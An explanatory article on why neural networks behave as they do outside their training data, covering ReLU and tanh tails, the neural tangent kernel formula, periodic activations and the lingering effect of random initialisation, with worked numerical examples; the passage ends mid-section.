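# How initialisation, architecture and activation functions shape neural network behaviour far from the training data

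## What does it mean for an input to be far from the training data?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, which are tuned until the function reproduces a set of examples. The examples cover only a small part of the inputs that the network could receive, but it returns an answer for any of them, such as a photograph of a street at night when it was trained only on daytime photographs, or a large number when it was trained only on small ones. *Extrapolation* is prediction outside the region that the training data cover. What a network outputs there depends heavily on choices that people make before training: the random starting values, the size and wiring of the network, and the simple nonlinear function inside each of its units. These choices contribute to the network's *inductive bias*, which is whatever leads a learning method to one function rather than others that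 fit the training data equally well.

### Layers, weights and training

The plainest kind of network is the multilayer perceptron (MLP). It takes a list of numbers, x, and passes it through a sequence of layers, each consisting of units. A unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total. This is the activation function. Two common choices are ReLU, max(0, z), which replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones alone, and tanh, an S-shaped curve that flattens out at −1 and 1. With a single layer of m units between input and output, the whole network is

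f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂·x + b₂) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x + bₘ).

Here σ is the activation function, wⱼ and bⱼ are the weights and bias of unit j, and aⱼ is that unit's weight in the output. Width is the number of units in a layer, and depth is the number of layers. Depth adds nothing unless the activation function is nonlinear, because a stack of linear layers is itself a linear function.

The usual initialisation draws each weight at random from a bell-shaped distribution with a chosen variance. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019) note in *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks* that gradient-based training cannot make progress if all the weights start at zero. Before it has seen any data, a network with random weights computes some arbitrary function of its input, called the initial function, f₀.

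A loss then measures how badly the network fits the examples, for instance by the average squared difference between its outputs and the correct answers. Gradient descent computes how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the step. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (Courtois, Morel and Arias, 2022) explains this procedure for non-specialists. Because the loss depends only on training examples, it affects a weight only if changing that weight would change the output at some training input.

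### Three ways of being far

*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) defines extrapolation as prediction outside the support of the training distribution, which is roughly the set of inputs that the process behind the training data could have produced. It measures extrapolation error as the average loss on inputs outside that set. Some work, such as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), instead uses "extrapolation" for inputs outside the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains the training points. The support-based definition covers at least three quite different situations.

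An input can lie in a direction seen in training but at a larger scale. Suppose a haulage firm trains a network on its fuel records, which cover trips of up to 100 kilometres with loads of up to one tonne, and then asks about a trip of 1,000 kilometres with ten tonnes. If x is the trip of 100 kilometres with one tonne, the new input is 10x, so both numbers are larger but their proportions are the same. Researchers who train networks to carry out algorithms call success on such inputs "value generalization". *Tropical Attention* (Hashemi, Teska and colleagues, 2025) defines this using test inputs that have the same length as the training inputs but magnitudes that never occurred in training.

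An input can also be far from the training data because it differs in a direction in which the data never varied. If the firm's records include a column for metres climbed, but every recorded trip crossed flat country, that column contains only zeros. A trip over even a small hill is then far from the data. *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space* (He, Tsai and Ward, 2022) works through the simplest version, a linear model that predicts ux + vy from data in which y, like the climb here, is always 0. The product vy is 0 whatever v is, so the loss does not depend on v, and gradient descent leaves v at its starting value. If that value was randomly set to 0.7, the trained model adds 0.7 litres for every metre of climb, and its fit to the flat trips would not reveal this.

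In the remaining case, the input combines familiar parts in a new way. For example, the training photos may show cows only on grass, while the new photo shows a cow on a beach. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* uses this example to illustrate image recognition that fails because it relies on the background. Biologists face the same problem when they try to predict the effects of several simultaneous interventions on cells from measurements of single interventions. *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* (2025) treats this task as a case of "compositional generalization", which requires assumptions that restrict the class of models.

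An input can also be far from the training data because it is a longer instance of a familiar task. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024) reports an experiment that trained transformers, the network design behind most language models, to count in sequences of up to 50 items and tested them on sequences of up to 400. The error rate rose sharply as soon as the sequences were longer than 50 items.

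These situations can overlap, as in a long trip through mountains with a heavy load, but they are worth distinguishing because different design choices matter most in each. The shape of the activation function matters a lot for inputs at a larger scale than the training data. The starting weights matter a lot when inputs change in a direction that didn't vary in training, and the architecture matters a lot for new combinations and longer instances.

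### Why the training data leave the answer open

Take the two functions

f(x) = x and g(x) = x + c·max(0, x − 1),

where c is any number. For every x up to 1 the added term is zero, so f and g are identical on the interval from −1 to 1. Any data from that interval that fit f perfectly also fit g perfectly, for every value of c. At x = 10 the added term equals 9c. With c = 1 the second function gives 19 there, with c = −2 it gives −8, and f gives 10. Both functions are easy for a network to represent: three ReLU units are enough for g, since x itself equals max(0, x) − max(0, −x). More data from the interval would not help, and neither would more accurate data. A single exact measurement at x = 1.5 would reveal c, because the functions differ by c/2 there, but the same ambiguity would then begin at 1.5.

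*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) uses a smoother pair of functions, which may look less contrived than g with its kink at x = 1. The pair is sin x and its degree-9 Taylor polynomial around zero. They differ by less than 1.1% between −π and π, but at x = 3π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796. A tanh network with five hidden layers of 256 units, trained on the sine between −π and π, had a relative error of 0.3% in that window and 155.9% between π and 3π. An otherwise identical network that received sin x and cos x as inputs instead of x had an error of 0.3% in both regions, so the error inside the window could not be used to predict which network would fail outside it.

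Aguilar and colleagues also prove a general limit. If two candidate processes differ by a typical amount ε inside the window, and someone has n measurements with noise of size σ, no test that uses only those measurements can identify the true process, whichever of the two it is, with a probability above Φ(√n·ε/2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 100 measurements, a gap of 0.01 and noise of 0.5, the bound is about 0.54, barely better than chance. For f and g the gap is zero, so the bound is one half however many measurements there are. The bound is restrictive only when the noise is much larger than the gap. Without noise, it is possible in principle to tell the sine from the polynomial with enough data, but ordinary selection methods can still choose the wrong model. In 300 trials, cross-validation, which scores candidates on held-out data from inside the window, picked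 the right one of four candidate models 81.3% of the time. Scoring the candidates on a strip just beyond the window picked the right one every time.

This ambiguity is easy to confuse with the *curse of dimensionality*, which means that the data needed to cover a space, or to learn a general function on it, grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In one benchmark by Aguilar and colleagues, the number of examples needed grew roughly as 4 to the power of the number of dimensions, from 16 for two dimensions to over a million for ten. The ambiguity doesn't depend on having many dimensions, because f and g have one input each and stay indistinguishable even when the data fill the whole interval.

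Universal approximation theorems do not determine what a trained network does far from its training data, although people sometimes read them that way. Textbooks such as *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) state them for compact sets, meaning closed and bounded regions. For any such region, continuous target function and tolerance, some sufficiently wide network stays within the tolerance of the target everywhere in the region. The theorems do not guarantee that training will find that network. They also give no reason to choose f over g, because on the region from −100 to 100 they guarantee that one network is close to f and, for every c, another is close to g.

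The universal approximation theorem does not limit the error outside the chosen region. In *Noncompact uniform universal approximation*, van Nuland (2023) points out that the usual versions allow errors that grow exponentially or faster with the size of the input. He also considers approximation over the whole input space at once, where networks can approximate any continuous function that approaches zero far away, but not even common functions such as sin x or eˣ without a specially tailored activation function.

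*Into the danger zone* (2026) notes that trained networks often predict well much further from the training data than pessimistic guarantees imply. It investigates how far stable extrapolation can reach if the target function is sufficiently regular. Assuming smoothness rules out the kink in g, for example. But someone has to add this assumption about the world, and it doesn't rule out either the sine or its polynomial.

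A network returns a number at x = 10 even if no training data lie nearby. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) explains that in a network built from linear pieces, the outermost piece continues past the edge of the data because no data lie there to produce another bend. Which piece ends up there depends on inductive bias. Xu and colleagues make the same point about networks in general. Gradient descent from a random start reaches only some of the functions that fit the training data, so networks' behaviour outside those data is more limited than their flexibility suggests.

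### A formula for very wide networks

For very wide networks, we can write down the function that training reaches by following how a training step changes the output at an input x outside the training set. To correct an error at a training input xᵢ, gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to that weight's influence on the output at xᵢ. This also changes the output at x, to the extent that the same weights influence it. Multiplying the two influences for each weight and summing over all the weights gives a single number, k(x, xᵢ). The function k is the *neural tangent kernel* (NTK). It acts as a measure of similarity between inputs, since a large k(x, xᵢ) means that a correction at xᵢ carries over strongly to x.

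In a very wide network each weight needs to move only slightly to fit the data, and k stays almost constant during training. The final output is then the initial output plus a weighted sum of the similarities between x and the training inputs, with the weights in that sum chosen so that all the training errors vanish. Solving for them gives

f(x) = f₀(x) + k(x, X) K⁻¹ (y − f₀(X)).

The symbols mean the following:

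- x is the new input, and f(x) is the output of the trained network there.
- X is the list of n training inputs, and y is the list of their correct answers.
- f₀ is the initial function, so f₀(X) lists its outputs at the training inputs, and y − f₀(X) lists the errors before training.
- k(x, X) is the row of n similarities between x and the training inputs.
- K is the n × n table of similarities among the training inputs themselves, and K⁻¹ is its inverse.

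Suppose there is a single training example, where the correct output is 2 and the initial function gives 0.5, an error of 1.5. At another input, the initial function gives −0.3, and that input's similarity to the training input is 0.4 times the training input's similarity to itself. The formula then gives the trained network's output at this other input as −0.3 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.3. If the similarity were zero, the output would stay at −0.3, the value set by the random initialisation.

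The kernel k depends on the architecture and the activation function. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018), which introduced this kernel, shows that in the limit of infinite width k depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the initial weights. The particular random draw of those weights affects the trained function through f₀. In Zhang and colleagues' equivalent description, training selects the function nearest to the initial one among all those that fit the data, with distance defined by k.

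Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, prove that the formula becomes exact as the width grows, given squared loss, a small enough learning rate and a K that has an inverse in the limit. They also found that it closely matched trained networks of practical size, such as a ReLU network with five hidden layers of 2,048 units trained on 256 images. The match improved with width but worsened with larger datasets. It was also worse late in training under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, which keeps pushing some outputs towards infinity. Zhang and colleagues exclude that loss from their results for a similar reason.

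The theorem of Lee and colleagues covers inputs of length at most 1, and their experiments used ordinary test images and points between two training inputs. Neither shows that a single network width is enough for the formula to hold at every distance, so its accuracy far from the data needs separate evidence.

Existing proofs also require very wide networks. *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Zhu, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that training converges in this way for tanh networks with one hidden layer, but it requires more than 10¹⁵ units for 16 training examples. The proof shows that this width is sufficient, but not that it is necessary. Experiments by Lee and colleagues suggest that far smaller networks often behave similarly, though no proof covers networks of ordinary size.

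The formula is a poor guide when training changes the hidden units substantially. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) contrasts this *feature-learning regime* with the *kernel regime*, in which the weights stay close to their starting values. In the kernel regime the architecture fixes the features regardless of the data, which *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) calls the theory's most widely discussed shortcoming. The boundary between the regimes is not sharp. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) found that the last hidden layer moved considerably even in very wide ReLU networks, where the theory suggests it should barely move.

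Part of the formula holds at any width. Building on a theorem by Pedro Domingos, Courtois and colleagues show that, for smooth activation functions and very small training steps, the trained output is still f₀(x) plus a sum of comparisons between x and the training inputs. Each comparison multiplies the error at one training input by the kernel at each moment of training and adds up the results. Because the kernel now changes during training, one has to train the network to find the sum.

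## How does the activation function set the output far along a straight line?

Scaling up the haulage trip of 100 kilometres with one tonne gives trips of 200 kilometres with two tonnes, 1,000 with ten, and so on. These inputs lie on a ray, a straight line outwards from the origin. Along a ray, the total inside each first-layer unit changes at a constant rate, so almost every total eventually becomes a large positive or negative number. From there on, only the activation function's behaviour at these extremes, called its tails, matters. ReLU grows steadily in one tail and is zero in the other, tanh is flat in both, and a sine wave keeps oscillating.

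### Why ReLU networks end in straight lines

Write a point on the ray as tu, where u is a direction of length 1 and t is the distance from the origin. In a network with one hidden layer, unit j receives the total t(wⱼ·u) + bⱼ. As t grows this changes sign at most once, at t = −bⱼ/(wⱼ·u). Beyond that switching point the unit either passes its total on unchanged or outputs zero for good. Once t is larger than every switching point, the output (leaving aside any constant added at the end) is

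f(tu) = t·Σ aⱼ(wⱼ·u) + Σ aⱼbⱼ,

where both sums run over the units that are still on. This is exactly a straight line in t. In a deeper network, the second layer then receives totals that are themselves straight lines in t, so each of its units can switch at most once more, and the same holds for every later layer. With an argument of this kind, Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, prove that ReLU networks of any depth and width end in a straight line along every ray. The slope can differ from one direction to another.

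This does not establish where the straight part begins. If wⱼ·u is tiny, unit j may not switch until t is in the millions. Counting switching points also doesn't help with the infinitely wide networks of kernel theory, which have infinitely many of them. For that case, Xu and colleagues give a stronger result in their Theorem 1, which covers networks with one hidden layer, trained with squared loss in the kernel regime. Along any direction v, the slope of the output between tv and (t + h)v comes within ε of a fixed value once t reaches order 1/ε, so doubling the distance halves the bound on the deviation.

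The reason is that a unit switches beyond distance t only if its weights are almost at right angles to v, and the share of randomly drawn weights this close to a right angle shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The constant in front of 1/t depends on the training data and the direction, so the theorem does not give a distance for any particular network. Its proof also uses the kernel formula without the initial function f₀, so the theorem describes only what training contributes.

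Xu and colleagues tested the prediction on networks of ordinary size, with one or three hidden layers of 64 to 512 units. The targets were quadratics and sums of cosines, square roots or absolute values, with one, two or eight inputs. For each of more than 2,000 combinations of dataset and settings, they picked 5,000 random directions and recorded about 100 outputs along each, starting at the edge of the training region and extending outward by ten times its range. They then fitted a straight line to each set of outputs and measured the fit with R², which equals 1 for a perfect line. In the main text they report that R² was above 0.99 in every case, but in the appendix they give the share above 0.99 as more than 96%. A line fitted to x² itself between 1 and 11 has an R² of about 0.956, so a threshold of 0.99 separates these outputs from a continued parabola, but less sharply than it might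 seem to.

A ReLU network can therefore continue a target correctly beyond the training data only if the target is nearly straight along rays. The networks in these experiments failed outside the data on the quadratic, cosine and square-root targets. With suitable settings, they succeeded on the sum of absolute values, which bends wherever a coordinate crosses zero but is straight along every ray from the origin. The same unbounded growth can make ReLU classifiers very confident far from the training data, although layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values for each input, changes this behaviour.

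### When the straight line is the right one

Even for a linear target, a ReLU network needs the correct slope in every direction. The function 3·max(0, x) − 5·max(0, −x) has slope 3 to the right of zero and slope 5 to the left, so it fits training data with only positive x exactly as well as 3x does. Because a ReLU network can bend at the origin, it needs data on both sides, whereas ordinary linear regression does not.

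Xu and colleagues prove that, in the kernel regime, a network with d inputs matches a linear target everywhere after training on 2d examples, if the examples are d mutually perpendicular points and their opposites. For three inputs, six examples are enough. They confirmed this by solving the kernel formula for 100 randomly rotated sets of such points, and the test error was zero up to rounding.

Their Theorem 2 replaces the special points with a more realistic condition. The training distribution must include a connected region with a point in every direction from the origin, such as a cube around the origin. As the number of examples grows, the output then converges to the linear target at every input, however distant. The training points can be close to the origin, because the theorem doesn't require them to reach any particular distance.

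The experiments on missing directions used networks of ordinary size with one, two or 32 inputs. Training coordinates had magnitudes up to 5 or 10, and test coordinates up to 20 or 50. Errors were small when the training data covered all directions. They were much larger when the first coordinate was 0.1 in every training example, or when some coordinates were only positive or only negative. The fixed coordinate resembles the haulage firm's column for metres climbed. The large errors with one-sided data are more surprising, because those data would have been ample for linear regression. Xu and colleagues connect this with misleading correlations. For example, if a photo collection shows camels only in deserts, some combinations of features are missing, and so are some directions.

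### Flat, smooth and curved tails

Far along a ray, each first-layer unit in a tanh network outputs a nearly constant value, usually close to 1 or −1. The later layers then receive nearly constant inputs, so the network's output also approaches a constant, as Ziyin and colleagues prove for any depth. Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) show in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* that with a single input variable, the output approaches this constant exponentially. For a positive weight w, tanh(wx + b) falls short of 1 by about 2e^(−2(wx + b)) when x is large. Units with large weights therefore flatten quickly, while units with small weights can keep rising for a long way. The edge of the training data affects where the output flattens only through the trained weights.

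The proofs by Ziyin and colleagues rely only on the activation function's tails, so they extend to smooth or modified versions of ReLU, such as Swish and Leaky ReLU. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in transformers, is flat in one tail, but a network of GELU units can still grow on both sides. *Exactness at Inference* reports an example with 64 GELU units trained on x² between −3 and 3. Thirty-four units had positive input weights and 30 had negative ones, so a different group of units kept growing on each side. The slopes far out were 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left, and at x = 200 the output was about 1,100, where the target is 40,000. Of 15 such networks with 4 to 128 units, 14 grew on both sides. In the other, all the input weights ended up positive, and the output levelled off on the left.

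With a quadratic activation function, z², the network's depth changes how the output grows far along the line. One hidden layer produces a polynomial of degree 2, two layers one of degree 4, and three layers one of degree 8. Xu and colleagues trained such networks on quadratic targets with inputs between −1 and 1 and tested them on inputs up to 5 in size. Networks with one hidden layer extrapolated well, but those with three did not.

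In these experiments, networks extrapolated well when the activation function resembled the target. Tanh networks continued tanh targets but not the other targets, and only if the training range was wide enough. The training inputs ran from −100 to 100 and the test inputs extended to 200. Tanh is almost flat beyond about 3, so the networks had to do little more than continue a constant. The results for cosine activations exclude networks that fitted their training data badly, which was a common problem.

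Other groups found the same pattern. Ziyin and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 512 units on x, tanh x, sin x and x², using inputs between −5 and 5 with a gap in the middle. Over 21 runs, the ReLU networks' outputs followed straight lines outside the data and the tanh networks' outputs levelled off, whichever function they had learned. Dakhmouche and Gorji's network used the sigmoid activation, an S-shaped curve like tanh that runs from 0 to 1. The network's mean squared error outside the data was 0.0018 for a tanh target, 0.218 for a quadratic and 1.172 for a sine.

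### A worked example: x² at x = 5

The networks below approximate x² on the interval from −1 to 1, and we evaluate them at x = 5, where the correct answer is 25. Their weights are hand-picked to keep the arithmetic short, and training would produce somewhat different ones.

A ReLU network with four units is

f(x) = ½max(0, x) + ½max(0, −x) + max(0, x − ½) + max(0, −x − ½).

The piecewise-linear network f equals x² at −1, −½, 0, ½ and 1, and between these points its error is at most 0.0625. Beyond x = ½ its slope is ½ + 1 = 1.5, so f(5) = 2.5 + 4.5 = 7, whereas 5² = 25. Adding units reduces this error only slightly. With kinks spaced h apart, the last piece has slope 2 − h and the output at 5 is 9 − 4h. As h shrinks and the fit on [−1, 1] improves, the output at 5 approaches 9, which is the value at x = 5 of the tangent to x² at x = 1.

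A tanh network with two units fits slightly better:

g(x) = 3 − 1.837·[tanh(1.146 + x) + tanh(1.146 − x)].

The network's largest error in approximating x² between −1 and 1 is 0.054. For large x, one tanh is close to 1 and the other close to −1, so they cancel and the output is close to 3. Multiplying x inside both tanh functions by a number w, and dividing 3 and 1.837 by w², gives a family of networks that approximate x² on the interval.

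| Network | Largest error from −1 to 1 | Output at x = 5 | Further out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 4 units, kinks 0.5 apart | 0.0625 | 7.0 | rises with slope 1.5 |
| ReLU, 20 units, kinks 0.1 apart | 0.0025 | 8.6 | rises with slope 1.9 |
| Tanh, 2 units, w = 1 | 0.054 | 3.0 | levels off at 3 |
| Tanh, 2 units, w = ½ | 0.004 | 11.1 | levels off at 12 |
| Tanh, 2 units, w = ¼ | 0.0003 | 22.1 | levels off at 48 |

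A good fit to the data largely determines a ReLU network's output far along the line, as long as no unit has a kink beyond the data. But the height at which a tanh network levels off depends on the starting weights and the course of training as well as on the data. A network with smaller weights inside the tanh stays close to x² for longer, but it needs much larger output weights (about 29 for w = ¼, against 1.8 for w = 1). Training from small random weights may never reach this combination.

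Trained networks behave in a similar way. *Exactness at Inference* also trained a sigmoid network on x² between −3 and 3. The network's output levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, well above 9, the value of x² at the edge of the data. Aguilar and colleagues trained an MLP on noisy values of x² between 1 and 2. Its error was 1.2% in that range and 85.1% between 2 and 10.

### Periodic activation functions

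Neither a straight tail nor a flat one can continue a repeating pattern such as the yearly course of temperature. Ziyin and colleagues therefore propose an activation function they call Snake,

Snake(x) = x + sin²(ax)/a,

where a sets the frequency. If two Snake units have opposite input weights, adding their outputs cancels x and leaves (1 − cos 2ax)/a. Pairs of units can thus supply cosines, and sums of shifted cosines with different frequencies can approximate any continuous, piecewise smooth periodic function. On this basis, Ziyin and colleagues prove that a wide enough Snake network can approximate such a function along the entire line. Like the universal approximation theorems, this does not guarantee that training will find the weights.

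The added x is meant to make training easier. A plain sine rises and falls, and shifting a unit's total input by 2π leaves its output unchanged, so the loss has infinitely many local minima. Snake's slope, 1 + sin(2ax), is never negative. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, Snake networks trained about as well as ReLU networks, while sine networks did worse.

The evidence that Snake continues real cycles is suggestive but limited. On weekly temperatures from the Japanese island of Minamitorishima, a Snake network with a trainable parameter a found the correct period, while ReLU and tanh networks failed to fit the data. Another Snake network was trained on 25 body-temperature readings that one person took over ten days. It predicted a minimum around 4 a.m., a time of day with no readings, and stayed between 35.5 and 37.5 °C, whereas the ReLU and tanh networks went above 39 °C within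 20 days. This experiment had no test set. Ziyin and colleagues also trained networks on a US stock index from 1995 to January 2020. Snake had the lowest error over the next four months, at 0.0089 against 0.0113 for ReLU, and it forecast a recession lasting until about early 2022. Four months is too short to confirm that the network had found an economic cycle of eight to ten years, and the training data contain at most about three such cycles.

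Belcak and Wattenhofer (2022), in *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks*, reached a much more negative conclusion. They found that Snake networks consistently fail to continue periodic signals, whether their frequencies are fixed or trainable. For trainable frequencies, a simple calculation shows part of the difficulty. Fit sin(ωx) to data from sin x between −L and L, with ω as the only adjustable number. For a long interval the mean squared error is approximately

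1 − sin(u)/u, with u = (ω − 1)L.

This is zero at the correct value, ω = 1, but it also has shallower dips on both sides, and gradient descent that starts in one of them stays there. The central dip extends only to about u = ±4.5. If the data cover five full periods on each side of zero, L is about 31.4, and ω has to start within about 14% of the correct value. More data would determine the frequency more precisely, but would also narrow the central dip, making it harder to start inside it.

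Belcak and Wattenhofer trained a single Snake unit on a signal from another Snake unit with a = 1, starting from values of a between 0.7 and 1.3. Most runs settled in a local minimum near their starting point, and few reached a = 1. In networks with 128 Snake units, the frequencies tended to increase during training. Since Snake divides sin²(ax) by a, a high frequency makes the wave very shallow, and the unit becomes nearly linear.

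Belcak and Wattenhofer's benchmark trained networks on five periods either side of zero and tested them out to ten periods, with signals between −1 and 1. The mean squared error was 0.375 for Snake with fixed frequencies, 0.391 for Snake with trainable frequencies and 0.209 for plain sine units. Predicting zero everywhere for a sine wave of amplitude 1 gives an error of 0.5. Recurrent networks, which predict each value from the preceding ones, scored between 0.071 and 0.081. The best method, at 0.046, trained a population of ReLU networks with different guesses of the period and generated new guesses from the most successful ones. This method had an advantage because it was set to search between 0.5 and 1, the same range from which the true periods were drawn.

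These results do not rule out success in favourable cases, such as the island temperatures, but they make it hard to rely on. Later work points the same way:

- *Quantum Sinusoidal Neural Networks* (2024) demonstrates bad local minima in sine networks of several sizes.
- In *Representing Sounds as Neural Amplitude Fields* (2026), sine networks for audio failed to converge unless the initialisation took the frequency into account.
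- *Precise Modeling of a Complex Solenoidal Magnetic Field* (2026) found that Snake beat tanh on a partly periodic magnetic field, but needed a modified version of Snake for good training. If the starting weights were too small, the network got stuck in false minima.

In *Extrapolation of Periodic Functions Using Binary Encoding of Continuous Numerical Values* (2025), an MLP with ordinary activation functions could not fit periodic targets, even inside the training region, when it received its input as a plain number.

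### A practical case: a settling building

A new building sinks as its weight drives water out of the soil, quickly at first and then more slowly. *A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering* (Kumar, 2025) tested whether networks can predict later settlement from early measurements. The reference settlement after t years was 100(1 − e^(−0.5t)) millimetres. Three networks, each with two hidden layers of 32 units, learned from 20 values in the first two years. All three fitted these values with a typical error of 2 to 3 millimetres.

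At year ten the correct settlement is 99.3 millimetres. The ReLU network predicted about 290, and the tanh and sigmoid networks predicted 60 to 61. An engineer relying on the ReLU network would expect almost three times the real settlement, while one relying on either of the others could conclude that the building had stopped sinking when more than a third of the settlement was still to come.

The ReLU error is larger than the tangent rule from the worked example predicts. At year two the curve has reached 63.2 millimetres and is rising by 18.4 a year, so its tangent reaches about 210 at year ten. The ReLU network's prediction of 290 implies a slope of about 28 a year. The slope of its last linear piece probably reflects a longer and steeper stretch of the record.

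The sigmoid result tests the idea that an activation function should resemble the target. The sigmoid and the target both level off exponentially, yet the prediction was 39% too low. The network could have represented the right curve, but training on the first two years did not lead to that solution. For large z the sigmoid is approximately 1 − e^(−z), so a single unit with a bias of 5 and a suitably large output weight stays within 0.7 millimetres of the reference curve at all times.

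Adding a physics penalty to the loss did not solve a similar problem in the same study. Kumar trained a tanh network on a damped oscillation, penalising violations of the equation of motion at 30 points in the first second. The network matched the exact solution during that second, but then drifted from it and no longer reproduced the oscillation by the two-second mark. The penalty had no effect at times when it was not evaluated during training.

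### Is there a general criterion?

*Exactness at Inference* (September 2026) proposes two conditions for exact extrapolation. The target must belong to the class of functions that the network can represent exactly, and the training data must determine which member of that class it is. For a ReLU network with one input, the target must therefore consist of straight pieces, with all its breakpoints inside the training region. The function |x| meets both conditions if the data include both sides of zero, and a ReLU network extrapolates it with almost no error. A sawtooth with fifty teeth fails the second condition if the data cover only three of them, even though a ReLU network could represent all fifty.

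The first condition is hard to dispute, since a network cannot match a function exactly everywhere if it cannot represent that function. But the criterion only separates exact from inexact continuation, and gives little indication of how quickly the error grows when the continuation is inexact. The tanh network with w = ¼ fails the criterion but still comes within 12% of x² at five times the training range, which may be good enough for some purposes. A saturating network can likewise stay close to a saturating target without having the right formula.

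The breakpoint version is too weak to guarantee success. A linear target with several inputs has no breakpoints, and a ReLU network can represent it, yet the networks of Xu and colleagues failed when the data left out some directions. The more general wording, that the data must determine the right function, covers this case. But even that does not guarantee success on periodic targets. A single sine unit can represent a sine wave exactly, and several periods of clean data determine the wave's frequency, but gradient descent often settles on the wrong frequency. Aguilar and colleagues found a related problem with x², whose graph is a straight line on logarithmic scales. Between 2 and 10, linear regression on the logarithms of the noisy data had an error of 3.2%, while an MLP given the same logarithms had an error of 83.3%.

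Even with one input, a network can extrapolate wrongly when all of the target's breakpoints lie inside the data. The target f(x) = x has no breakpoints, so it meets this criterion on the interval from −1 to 1, but a ReLU network can fit the same data with x + c·max(0, x − 1), as in the earlier example. The criterion restricts where the target bends but not where the network does. In a network with one hidden layer, training does not correct a unit that is off for every training example, so its bend beyond the data stays where the random starting weights put it.

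## What does random initialisation leave behind where the data do not reach?

Besides units that are off for every training example, random initialisation leaves two other traces that don't show up in the training error. Part of the initial function f₀ survives in the trained function, and even units that respond to the data can have weights that don't affect the training loss.

### What remains of the initial function

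The formula for very wide networks was

f(x) = f₀(x) + k(x, X) K⁻¹ (y − f₀(X)).

Multiplying out the bracket separates the correct answers y from the initial outputs f₀(X):

f(x) = k(x, X) K⁻¹ y + f₀(x) − k(x, X) K⁻¹ f₀(X).

Zhang and colleagues state this decomposition as a theorem. The term k(x, X) K⁻¹ y is the function that training with the same kernel would reach if the initial function were zero everywhere. The last term replaces y with f₀(X), so it is the function the network would learn from a zero start if the targets were the initial function's values at the training inputs. The trained function is therefore the zero-start solution, plus the initial function, minus the network's fit to the initial function.

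At a training input xᵢ, the row k(xᵢ, X) is simply row i of K. Multiplying it by K⁻¹ picks out entry i of the list that follows, so the fit to the initial function equals f₀(xᵢ) and the last two terms cancel. Elsewhere the fit is only a guess at f₀ based on n of its values, and the difference

r(x) = f₀(x) − k(x, X) K⁻¹ f₀(X)

stays in the trained function. In the earlier example with one training point, the initial function was 0.5 at that point and −0.3 at another input, whose relative similarity was 0.4. The zero-start solution there is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, and r is −0.3 − 0.4 × 0.5 = −0.5, which gives 0.3 as before. The correct answers do not appear in r. If the correct output at the training point were 200 instead of 2, the zero-start solution would rise to 80, but r would still be −0.5.

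Changing the regression loss doesn't remove r either. Zhang and colleagues prove that in the kernel regime every loss in a broad class leads to the same trained function. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 500 units on four points from sin 4x, once with squared errors and once with fourth powers of the errors, and the two trained curves overlapped at all the test points.

On average, r makes predictions worse. The usual initialisation is symmetric, so initial functions average to zero over random draws, and r does too. If the zero-start solution misses the target by e at some input, the trained network misses it by e + r. The average of (e + r)² is e² plus the average of r², because the cross term 2er averages to zero. Zhang and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the error over a bounded region. A lucky draw can still help, and so could an initial function derived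 from related tasks. More data in a region shrink r there, but a wider network does not, because f₀ keeps roughly the same size at any width under the scaling used in kernel theory.

Far along a ray, the initial function of a ReLU network is a straight line, so r generally adds a random slope to the slope described in Xu and colleagues' theorem.

### Starting from an output of zero

Very small starting weights would make f₀ negligible, but they slow training down and change the kernel. Zhang and colleagues instead propose *antisymmetric initialisation*, which uses two copies of a network g with identical starting weights:

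f(x) = [g(x; θ) − g(x; θ′)] / √2, with θ′ = θ at the start.

The initial output is exactly zero at every input. The copies still learn because f increases with one copy's output and decreases with the other's, so training moves their weights apart. Each copy contributes half of the original kernel, so the total is still k. In the kernel regime, training therefore reaches the zero-start solution, but the network needs twice as many weights.

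An older "doubling trick" duplicates only the units of the last hidden layer and gives the duplicates opposite output weights. This also makes the initial output zero, but Zhang and colleagues show that it doubles the kernel contributions of the last two layers and removes those of all earlier layers.

The decomposition accurately predicted the output of a network with two hidden layers of 5,000 units, trained on ten points from sin 4x between −1 and 1. The starting weights had ten times the usual standard deviation, which makes f₀ large, and the trained network fluctuated between the data points. Antisymmetric initialisation made the curve flatter. The decomposition also predicted the outputs well on Boston house prices, with 400 training examples and a hidden layer of 100,000 units, and antisymmetric initialisation gave a much smaller test error.

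Outside the kernel regime, the evidence is qualitative. Zhang and colleagues trained a network with four hidden layers of 400 units on the MNIST handwritten digits, using cross-entropy loss and the optimiser Adam. Antisymmetric initialisation made training faster and improved test results, with the largest advantage early in training. Accuracy exceeded 90% after one pass through the data.

All these experiments used test inputs from the same range or dataset as the training inputs, so they show that f₀ causes errors between training points but don't measure its effect further away. The first two also used oversized starting weights, which exaggerate the effect.

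### Weights that the data never test

The linear model ux + vy, trained on data in which y is always 0, is the simplest case of the decomposition. The model's fit to its own initial outputs recovers ux but not vy, so r = vy. In a network with hidden units, an input that never varies has more complicated effects. Consider two ReLU units whose outputs are added:

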